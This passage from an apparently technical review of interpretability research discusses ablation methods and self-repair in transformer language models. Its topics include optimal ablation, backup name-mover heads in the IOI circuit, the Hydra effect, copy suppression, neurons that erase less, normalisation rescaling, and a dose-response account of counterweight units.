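a* = argmin over a of E[ L( Y(x | do(Z = a)), Y(x) ) ]

Here Y is the model's full prediction, and the loss L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. The component's importance is the average loss that remains with a* in place.

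The argument for using the minimum is that no constant carries any information about the prompt. If one constant does more damage than another, the excess must therefore come from spoofing, not from lost information. Resampling can't have a lower average loss than a*, because its loss is an average over the values it inserts, and each of those would do at least as much damage as a* if used as a constant. The same proof covers every total ablation.

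For the invented head, let the loss be the squared error in the unit's output, averaged over the four kinds of prompt. The optimal constant is then 5.5, which makes the unit output its average of 2.5.

| Ablation | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.5 |
| Resample | 10.5 |
| Mean | 5.5 |
| Optimal | 5.25 |

Resampling exactly doubles the optimal error here, because the donor's deviation from the average adds to the current prompt's.

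Li and Janson found larger gaps when they ablated the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss by construction, so only the size of the gap is informative. If their argument is right, most of the damage measured with the older methods on this task comes from spoofing.

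They also compared the resulting rankings with those from counterfactual prompts, which they consider the best earlier method where suitable prompts exist. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation therefore produces rankings close to those from counterfactual prompts without requiring anyone to design the prompts. It also lets small circuits account for more of the model's behaviour.

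In a third experiment, Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual prompt from GPT-2 XL using optimal constants instead of noise. Restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last position then recovered up to 42.6 percent of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2 percent under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 percent with optimal constants and 7.0 percent with noise. Optimal constants thus give a much sharper contrast between important and unimportant layers, but nobody can check this contrast against an independent record of where the model stores these facts.

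No formula gives a*, so researchers search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps per component and ends the search early if the loss on separate prompts stops improving. The search can settle on a vector that the component never produces, and Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain because every available value may give the model some information. Optimal ablation also scores any component with a constant output as zero, however much the model relies on that output, because the best constant is the output itself.

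Optimal ablation also doesn't stop later components from compensating. The result is still a total effect, and it is the smallest that any total ablation can give, so it can understate the contribution of a component that has backups.

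## Self-repair: definition and evidence

Even the gentlest ablation measures a total effect, which includes whatever later parts of the model do in response. Rushing and Nanda isolate that response by subtraction. They ablate a head, record the change in the logit of the correct next token, and subtract the change in the head's own direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If downstream components did not respond to the ablation, the change in the logit would equal the change in the head's direct effect (ΔDE), and self-repair would be zero. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.2. A replacement output from unrelated text rarely promotes the correct token, so ΔDE is about −0.5, and self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The rest of the model has made up about 0.3 of the 0.5 that the head no longer supplies.

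During self-repair, the model's activations change but its weights stay the same, although the term suggests a lasting change. The ablation changes the input to later components, which apply their usual functions to it and therefore produce different outputs. The next run without the ablation gives the original answer.

### Reading the measure

The meaning of the result's sign depends on the sign of the head's direct effect. The cases below are invented, except for the partial repair in the second row.

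| Head's direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Excessive repair: the ablation raises the correct logit |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that lowers the correct logit |

The last two rows have the same score but opposite meanings. In downstream breakage, removing the head makes later components contribute less to the logit, so the logit falls by more than the head's own contribution. Rushing and Nanda don't count this as self-repair.

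Self-repair also differs from plain redundancy because it requires some later part of the computation to change when a component is ablated. If two heads each add 1.0 to the correct logit regardless of what the other does, the model may still give the right answer with either one missing. But ablating one lowers the logit by the full 1.0, so self-repair is zero.

Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair does not distinguish a backup from erasure. McGrath and colleagues' toy model represents both as y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input, x is an early signal that normally equals u, and f is the later response. An erasing component only has to read x and write its negative, while a backup needs its own access to u and an output that depends on whether x is present. In both cases, removing x takes away a direct effect equal to u but leaves y unchanged, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives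 0 − (−u) = u. McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" only for the backup, while Rushing and Nanda's measure covers both.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found the first case by accident, when they ablated the three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had made small positive contributions were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers worked against the answer less, and one of them, head 10.7, now favoured it.

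Wang and colleagues named eight of the newly prominent heads backup name movers. They chose heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2 percent, a selection they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 and 9.7 attend mainly to "John", the wrong answer.

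Gong and colleagues later added up each group's direct contributions to the logit difference before and after setting the three name movers to zero.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

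The logit difference would have fallen to about 0.05 if the rest of the model had not responded, but it fell only to 2.29, so the response offset roughly 89 percent of the loss. The remaining drop of 0.28 is 11 percent of the original logit difference, about twice the proportion that Wang and colleagues found. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 templates, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and mainly one sentence pattern.

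Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to the eight backups, but by their own figures the backups account for only about half of the compensation. The total contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose by as much. Some of both increases may be due to rescaling, since the contributions after removal are calculated with the final normalisation of the ablated run.

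The backups' response appears to affect the answer. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this is a weak control because the standard deviation was 0.37.

The same experiments show that total effects can rank the components of this circuit badly. Zeroing the S-inhibition heads, which write almost nothing directly towards either name, caused a drop of 1.31. This was more than four times the drop from zeroing the name movers, which write nearly the whole answer.

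### The Hydra effect

The IOI result came from one small model and one narrow task. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour during factual recall in Chinchilla 7B, a model more than fifty times larger. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt names the baseball player Honus Wagner and continues "professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the token the intact model ranked highest, relative to the average logit. For every layer, they computed the direct effects of the attention heads as a group and of the MLP. They then ablated each in turn at the last position, replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts and averaging the results.

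For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect implied. The researchers had expected at least as much damage, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The direct effect and the total effect of ablation were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

In individual example prompts, ablating the heads of one layer caused the heads of layer 20, a later layer, to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit and now did so less. A single ablation could therefore produce both of the toy model's patterns, with one layer acting as a backup and others reducing their erasure.

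To measure this across all the prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all layers after the ablated one, and called the sum the compensatory effect. For each layer, they fitted a line relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect that the ablation removed. The slope indicates how much of the loss later layers restore, and the variance explained indicates how consistently they do so.

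The relationship was strong only in the middle and later-middle layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers had little after them that could compensate. Where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The slope was below one for every layer after layer 13, so the repair was incomplete on average.

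The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92 percent of the variance. The size of the response therefore closely followed the size of the loss, though this doesn't mean that 92 percent of the loss was recovered. Almost all of the compensation for ablating layer 23 came from MLP layers that erased less, so it isn't a good example of new heads replacing old ones. Later attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier in the model.

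These experiments removed all the heads in a layer at once, which is a much larger disturbance than removing one head. They also measured only the logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that the ablated layer may have supplied other information to later layers, and that they can't tell whether the compensating layer replaces that information too.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether removing a single head from a model running on ordinary text also triggers self-repair. They resample-ablated each head separately and measured the logit of the token that actually came next. The text came from the Pile, a large, varied collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They generally used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for others, including Llama-7B.

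Each head matters to only a small share of tokens, so an average over all tokens would be mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore also measured each head on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families. In Pythia-1B, self-repair occurred even in the last layer, which no other head or MLP layer follows, so some of the repair must come from the final normalisation.

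The repair was usually partial, so ablating these heads still lowered the correct logit, but by less than their direct effects implied. The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 in Pythia-410M underwent repair on average, but on individual tokens the repair could be much smaller than the head's direct effect or larger than it. When it was larger, removing a head that had supported the correct token improved the model's prediction.

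Some heads showed no clear relationship between their direct effect and the result of ablating them. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, for example, has substantial direct effects, but they don't predict how much the logit changes when the head is ablated. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same pattern with whole layers. Rushing and Nanda suspected that it arose because removing a whole layer is too drastic, but it also appeared with single heads.

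This variation makes it hard to state how much repair occurs on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and the rest of the model's contribution shifts by 0.2 after the ablation, repair is 2,000 percent of the direct effect, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda got sensible percentages only after selecting tokens with high direct effects and limiting each value to between 0 and 100 percent. They warn that these choices substantially affect the results. They also reject simple rules, such as that all heads in late layers recover 70 percent of their direct effect.

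The measure applies only to heads that contribute directly to the next-token prediction, so it can't show whether other components compensate for the loss of a head that mainly supplies information to later components. Rushing and Nanda report an anecdotal impression that previous-token and induction heads do not undergo self-repair.

All three studies ablated part of the model and then looked for what had changed. Ahmad and colleagues note that this method reveals cases of compensation but no rule for predicting which components will compensate. They add that every compensating component found so far is in a late layer.

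### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair on IOI in six Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They zeroed increasing numbers of the heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Because the ten strongest such heads contribute different amounts in different models, removing the same number from each would not be a fair comparison, so they estimated the effect in each model of removing heads that together accounted for 0.5 of the logit difference.

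In Pythia-410M, the rest of the model restored about 0.55, slightly more than the ablation had removed. In Pythia-12B, it restored less than a quarter of the loss, leaving about 0.38. OPT, another model family, showed the same trend. Ablating a single head may therefore measure its contribution more accurately in larger models, at least on this task.

Size can't be the only factor, since about 70 percent of the loss was restored when whole middle layers of Chinchilla 7B were resample-ablated on factual prompts. Gupta and colleagues also report a net response, in which helpful and harmful changes cancel out, but they found that some backup heads still helped preserve the answer in every model, including the largest.

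In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the heads' weights instead of zeroing their outputs. This is called quantisation and is commonly used to make models cheaper to run, though they deliberately chose poor settings. Ten heads in Pythia-410M lost 1.70 of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The heads were still active and their outputs still depended on the prompt, so compensation also occurs when outputs are not replaced with zeros.

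### Deleting heads and layers

Well before they measured self-repair, researchers knew that trained networks could keep working after parts were removed. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie removed layers from residual networks for image classification. In these networks, as in transformers, each layer adds to a running sum. McGrath and colleagues summarise the 2016 work as concluding that these networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, that most of the paths that matter are short, and that layers often don't depend on one another. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig showed that a transformer can lose individual attention heads without a significant loss of performance. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be part of the reason.

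Deletion studies alone can't confirm self-repair, because they measure only the net effect on the output. Deleting a head may have little effect because the head does nothing on most text, because another head does the same work, because later components were already erasing its output, or because later components compensate when it is gone. Deleting components one at a time also doesn't show what happens when several are deleted together. GPT-2 small can still do the IOI task when any one of its MLP layers after the first is deleted, but not when all of them are.

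Gupta and colleagues combine the two lines of research by measuring both direct contributions and the remaining damage. When they deleted half the heads at once, sparing those that suppress the answer, repair was again weaker in larger models. Such a deletion also removes heads that might have compensated for the others. They conclude that compression that barely harms a small model can substantially harm a large one, so tolerance for deletion at one model size is poor evidence of tolerance at another.

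### Consequences for finding circuits

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair doesn't necessarily prevent researchers from finding circuits, because they only need to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, not measure its exact effect. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. Suppose two heads have direct effects of 2.0 and 1.0, and all the others are below 0.05. If repair hides 70 percent of every effect, the first two still measure 0.6 and 0.3, well above the others. McGrath and colleagues similarly expect automated searches to retain some signal because compensation is usually incomplete.

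The argument works best if repair reduces all effects by a similar proportion. If repair hides 98 percent of the first head's effect and none of the others', the first head's measured effect is 0.04 and it falls among the unimportant ones. Rushing and Nanda accept that uneven repair could lead researchers to include or exclude borderline components wrongly. McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. This suggests a more serious problem, because repair would then hide the largest effects most.

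Rushing and Nanda also acknowledge that repair may be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts, or with particular ablation methods. Researchers usually look for circuits on such narrow sets. On one of them, IOI, the ablation hid about 89 percent of the name movers' combined contribution.

The argument also does not cover the backup heads. Repair reduces the large effect measured when a name mover is ablated, but ablating a backup has little effect while the name movers are still working, so a search that ablates one head at a time can find the name movers and miss the heads that would replace them.

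## Mechanisms that produce self-repair

The more unevenly self-repair acts across components, the more it distorts a ranking of their importance, and how evenly it acts depends partly on its cause. Researchers have identified three causes so far: the final normalisation rescales the logits, some attention heads stop suppressing a token once nothing predicts it, and some MLP neurons stop cancelling an output that is no longer there.

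### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Only the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream r by the scaling factor S, can explain the repair that Rushing and Nanda found in the last layer of Pythia-1B. They had originally expected nearly all repair to come from later heads and MLP layers.

Suppose the ablation changes the head's output by Δ and the scaling factor from S to S′. Leaving the constant aside, the correct token's logit was u·r / S and is now u·(r + Δ) / S′, which equals (S/S′) × (u·r / S + u·Δ / S). The first term in the brackets is the original logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original scaling factor. Subtracting the original logit gives

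Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit changes by −0.31. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, or 38 percent of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output. A 2 percent rescaling can offset this much of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually far larger than one head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda report that in many models a direct effect above 1 is substantial, while the logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more.

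The ratio exceeds 1 when the ablation shortens the stream, because S is proportional to the stream's length after mean subtraction. Components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement won't restore the lost length. In the hypothetical example below, the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 2. Zero ablation removes the output, and resampling replaces it with another vector of length 2 at right angles to the rest.

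| Direction of the head's output relative to the rest | Original length | Ratio under zero ablation | Ratio under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 12.0 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| At right angles | 10.2 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Opposite | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Zero ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream even when the head's output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, but resampling reduces it only when the original output pointed partly in the same direction as the rest.

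Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, the ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66 percent under resampling, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Selecting these tokens makes the effect stronger, because other components are probably predicting the same token there. The type of ablation mattered less for one last-layer head of GPT-2 small, where all three types produced similar ratios.

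Rescaling can make a helpful head look harmful. With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.05 and a direct-effect change of −0.3, the formula gives 0.50 − 0.315, so ablating the head raises the correct logit by about 0.19. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zeroed a last-layer Pythia-160M head that supported the correct token. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

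Rescaling only multiplies differences that other components have already produced, so it cannot supply a missing answer. It therefore cannot be the main cause of repair in the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, they measured a logit difference of 2.29. Rescaling would have had to multiply the remaining difference of about 0.05 more than fortyfold to reach that value, so other components must have changed their outputs.

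Normalisation contributes more on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens on which each head had its highest direct effects, divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, and limited each result to between 0 and 100 percent. The average was around 30 percent across many layers and models. They treat this as a rough guide, partly because of the limits. Rescaling often restores more than a head's entire direct effect, and each such token counts as 100 percent, so the same average could arise from complete repair on 30 percent of tokens and none on the others. In places they also call the figure a share of self-repair, although their calculation divides by the direct effect.

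Ahmad and colleagues later reported a much lower figure from a different task, in which a model reads a statement and answers True or False. In each model they studied, one or two neurons carry about half of the preference for the right answer. They replaced these neurons' activations with the values from a partner prompt whose statement has the opposite truth value, and in some runs pushed them several times further in the same direction. They then measured the change in a later neuron's contribution to the answer. For the neurons they checked, rescaling could account for at most 4.5 percent of this change, and at most 0.6 percent when they did not push the activations past the partner prompt's values.

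The 4.5 percent comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 to +4.08 under the most extreme intervention. The residual-stream vector had become longer, so the normalisation multiplied existing contributions by 0.890. This alone would have moved −2.86 to −2.55, a change of 0.31 out of the total 6.94. It couldn't have made the contribution positive, because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change a number's sign.

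The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Rushing and Nanda compare the effect of rescaling on the whole correct logit with a single head's direct effect. At a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 10 gains 0.20, which is 40 percent of a direct effect of 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues measure how much rescaling changes one neuron's contribution, and at the same ratio a contribution of −2.86 changes by only 0.06. They also replace activations with opposite or exaggerated values, which can lengthen the stream, whereas deleting an output usually shortens it. They accept that their result does not apply to deletion, for which they still recommend holding the scaling factor fixed.

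### Copy suppression

Later attention heads can restore part of a logit by suppressing it less. The best-understood case is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* traces its behaviour on ordinary text through three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they raise the logit of "love".
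2. The head's query at the last position matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends to it.
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

The head's weights fit this account. When the researchers built a query from a token's unembedding vector, the best-matching key belonged to the same token for 95.72 percent of the vocabulary. When they made the head attend to a single token, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most for 84.70 percent of the vocabulary. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

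To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers replaced most of the head's output with an average. They kept only what the head copied from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The predictions moved 23.1 percent as far as they did when the researchers removed the head's direct effect entirely, so they claim that copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of the head's behaviour.

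This percentage is 82 when measured by the average change in the model's loss, but 45 when measured by the size of the change on each token, whether good or bad. Similar restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a high score alone doesn't prove copy suppression. However, head 10.7 scored higher than any other head tested, and the evidence from its weights does not depend on this measure.

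The second step connects this mechanism to self-repair. In the IOI task, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", which causes heads 10.7 and 11.10 to attend to "Mary" and lower that logit. When the name movers are ablated, the two heads attend to "Mary" less and so suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* tested this by replacing the name-mover outputs that the two heads received, and nothing else, with outputs from prompts containing unrelated names. Head 10.7 then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than the first "John" on average, and for head 11.10 the gap was 0.0006.

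When the researchers also ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change in the direct contributions of later components. The same process works between the two negative heads. If head 10.7 has already lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often leads 11.10 to suppress the token more. This compensates for the loss of a head that lowers a logit, whereas the heads ablated in the IOI case raise one.

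Backup heads, like the name movers, raise the logit of a name they attend to, but they attend to it less when a name mover has already copied it.

| Head type | When the name movers predict "Mary" | When the name movers are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to "Mary" more and lower its logit | Attend to "Mary" less, so lower its logit less |
| Backup heads | Attend to "Mary" less, so raise its logit less | Attend to "Mary" more and raise its logit more |

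The evidence for this difference comes from the weights, which the researchers used to calculate, for 141 names, how a name mover's output would affect the match between a later head's query and each name's key. Copying a name increased the negative heads' attention to it and decreased the backup heads' attention to it.

This explains how the backups' attention shifts, but not what they detect. The researchers tested whether it is the unembedding vector of "Mary", the direction that raises that token's logit. They separated this direction from the rest of the name movers' output and passed changes in each part to the later heads' queries, with the normalisation fixed. Most backup heads responded in much the same way when the change left out the "Mary" direction, so they must be responding mainly to something else that the name movers write. Nobody has identified what it is.

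Even head 10.7 relies only partly on the unembedding direction. Adding more of the "Mary" direction to its query steadily increased its attention to "Mary", but the rest of the name movers' output had slightly more effect on whether it attended to "Mary" or "John". On ordinary text, restricting the head's queries to the unembedding directions of the tokens in the prompt preserved only 25 percent of its effect. Allowing for related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61 percent.

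The 39 percent figure applies to one task in one small model. Copy-suppressing heads also exist in Pythia models of up to about six billion parameters and in Llama-2, though they are weaker in Llama-2. On the IOI task, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 showed no clear division between heads that support the right name and heads that oppose it. The researchers suspect that these models perform the task differently.

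### Neurons that erase less

MLP neurons can also restore a logit after an ablation by opposing it less. McGrath and colleagues observed this in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda later traced it to individual neurons and called it anti-erasure. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own direct effect on the logit. Comparing this effect before and after an ablation shows how much repair the neuron provides.

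The researchers first resample-ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, in the layer before the last. For each of the 2 percent of tokens where the last MLP layer did the most repair, they found the neuron in that layer that contributed most to the repair. On many of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always supported the correct token. Measuring only the whole layer would therefore have shown its support for the correct token increasing, but not that part of the increase came from a neuron suppressing that token less.

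Rushing and Nanda then measured how concentrated the repair was among neurons. They ablated one late head in each of four models, selected the 2 percent of tokens where the head had its highest direct effect, and ranked the neurons in the final MLP layer by how much of that effect each restored. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect on more than 40 percent of these tokens. They report anecdotally that the repair by a few neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's repair.

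Many of the other neurons also changed. If thousands of neurons change slightly at random, some will always appear to help, and the largest helpful changes can add up to more than the net repair because harmful changes cancel part of them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 percent of the neurons in these layers changed negligibly, and that the rest had small changes that largely cancelled but were considerable in total size. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired most, out of 4,096, accounted for only about half of the total absolute change. A small set of neurons may therefore explain much of the net repair without explaining most of what the layer does after an ablation.

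The repairing neurons also vary from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda recorded the ten neurons that repaired most on each selected token. No neuron appeared in the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens, although the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt. This may be because different neurons suppress different families of related words, so the text determines which are active. A list of repairing neurons from one set of prompts may therefore be of little use on another.

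### Separating the sources

Rushing and Nanda divide the repair of a head between these sources by recording every component's direct effect before and after the ablation:

self-repair = Σ ΔDE of later heads + Σ ΔDE of later MLP layers + normalisation

They calculate all the direct effects with the original scaling factor, so the first two sums exclude the effect of rescaling. The normalisation term is the remaining repair.

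Freezing parts of the model gives the same division experimentally. Suppose removing a head subtracts 0.50 from a logit of 10, later heads add 0.10 in response, later MLP layers add 0.05, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02.

| What the experimenter lets change after the ablation | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.50 | 0 |
| Final normalisation only | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| Later components only | −0.35 | 0.15 |
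| Later components and final normalisation | −0.16 | 0.34 |

When the later components and the normalisation are both free to change, the parts add up to the total almost exactly, apart from a small amount due to rescaling the later components' own response. When Rushing and Nanda froze every later component and let only the normalisation change, the logit differed significantly from its value with the normalisation frozen too, so rescaling is itself a source of repair. Distinguishing anti-erasure, copy suppression and backup heads requires looking at individual components. A component that lowered the logit before the ablation and lowers it less afterwards is releasing suppression, while one that contributed little before and raises the logit afterwards is acting as a backup.

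Breaking self-repair down by component shows where it enters the logit but not always what started it. Each later component normalises the residual stream before reading it, so removing a head can rescale that component's input and change its output. The breakdown attributes this change to the component, and freezing the final normalisation doesn't prevent this. Freezing it also gives a logit that the ablated model never produces, so it helps to show which components responded but doesn't predict the effect of removing the head.

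The known mechanisms leave much of self-repair unexplained. The published percentages can't be added to find out how much, because they measure different things. The 30 percent for normalisation is a share of direct effects on ordinary text, the 39 percent for copy suppression is a share of the increase in other components' contributions on IOI, and the neuron results come from a few late heads on selected tokens. The signal that activates backup heads is still unknown, as is the role of the many small changes in MLP neurons. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that one law covers these cases.

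## Whether compensation is a response to damage or present beforehand

In self-repair, a later component contributes more to the answer after researchers ablate an earlier one. The term suggests that the later component responds to the loss, and researchers have drawn that conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the later component opposes the earlier one on every ordinary run, in proportion to the earlier one's signal. On their account, ablation removes the signal, so the opposition stops.

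Both sides agree that the later component's output changes and its weights don't. They disagree about whether the upstream signal already affects how much that component contributes in the intact model, or makes no difference until most of the signal is gone. A standard ablation can't settle this because it compares only two states, with and without the ablated component's usual output. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually.

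### The dose scale

The experiments mainly used the True or False task described earlier, in which one or two neurons, called the core, carry about half of the model's preference for the right answer. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in only one detail. The experiments included only pairs that the intact model judged correctly.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement under study and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. To give the neuron a dose λ, the experimenter sets its activation to

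a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value. A dose of 0 sets it midway between that value and the partner's, where it favours neither answer. A dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value, which signals the opposite answer, and doses below −1 push it past that value.

Any ablation also falls on this scale, because replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. For example, a neuron's activation might be 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner.

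| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation doubles this neuron's signal instead of removing it, and on the true statement it also reverses the signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference prompts contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but individual pairs can receive very different doses. The formula divides by the contrast, so pairs with similar activations receive large doses. The largest that Ahmad and colleagues found was 5.1. In the IOI circuit, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 gave a dose outside −1 to 1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 percent for name mover 9.9.

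This could explain some of the variation in self-repair between prompts. The same ablation disrupts each prompt by a different amount, so a later component that responds consistently to disruption would still appear erratic. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this explanation on ordinary text, where prompts don't come in natural pairs.

### Own contribution and gain

Ahmad and colleagues next measure how much a later unit contributes at each dose by nesting a second intervention inside the first. They set the core to a dose, run the model and record the margin between the right and wrong answers. They then repeat the run, replacing the later unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core has been given the same dose. The unit's contribution E is the amount by which the margin falls, so a negative E means that the unit was reducing the margin. The model recomputes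 everything after the unit, so E is a total effect, whereas most studies of self-repair measure direct contributions.

For doses between −1 and 1, they claim that

E(dose) = own + gain × dose

The own term is the unit's contribution at dose 0. The core doesn't distinguish the two answers at that dose, so the unit must get this information by other routes. The gain measures how strongly the core's signal affects the answer through this unit. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay.

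The table compares two hypothetical components. The counterweight has an own term of 0.5 and a gain of −2, and the dormant unit contributes nothing until the dose falls below 0.25.

| Dose | Counterweight | Dormant unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact model) | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Removing the signal raises both contributions by 2.0, so recording only the increase in a study would not distinguish the units. The measurements at 0.5 and −0.5 distinguish them because the counterweight changes by the same amount at every step, while the dormant unit changes once. Of the counterweight's increase, 1.5 comes from the end of its opposition, and 0.5 is support that the opposition had outweighed.

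A counterweight doesn't have to oppose the answer in the intact model, because the definition requires only a negative gain. With an own term of 3 and a gain of −1, a unit would contribute 2 in the intact model and 3 without the core's signal. Most people would call that a backup that was already partly active. The two terms can also nearly cancel, as in neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral-7B, which has an own term of 0.095 and a gain of −0.093. Its fitted contribution in the intact model is only 0.002, so it looks dormant there, although the core affects it strongly relative to its size.

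### How well the law fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested units in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. Before applying any dose, they used the weights alone to choose units that strongly raise or lower the logits of words related to truth or falsity. Of these units, 81 come after a core neuron, so it can affect them. Of those 81, 54 are MLP neurons, and most of the others are directions in the outputs of attention heads.

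They fitted a line to each unit at doses of 1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 units, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had gains indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Summed over true and false statements, the strongest counterweight in Gemma went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 at a dose of −7.

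After fixing the lines, the researchers measured every unit at doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance in these new measurements, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9 percent of a unit's range. Units that switched on abruptly would not usually produce this result. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so these measurements show that the response is smooth, not that it is straight. A curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the line's squared error. The curvature was slight, and allowing for it typically changed the gains by no more than 2.5 percent.

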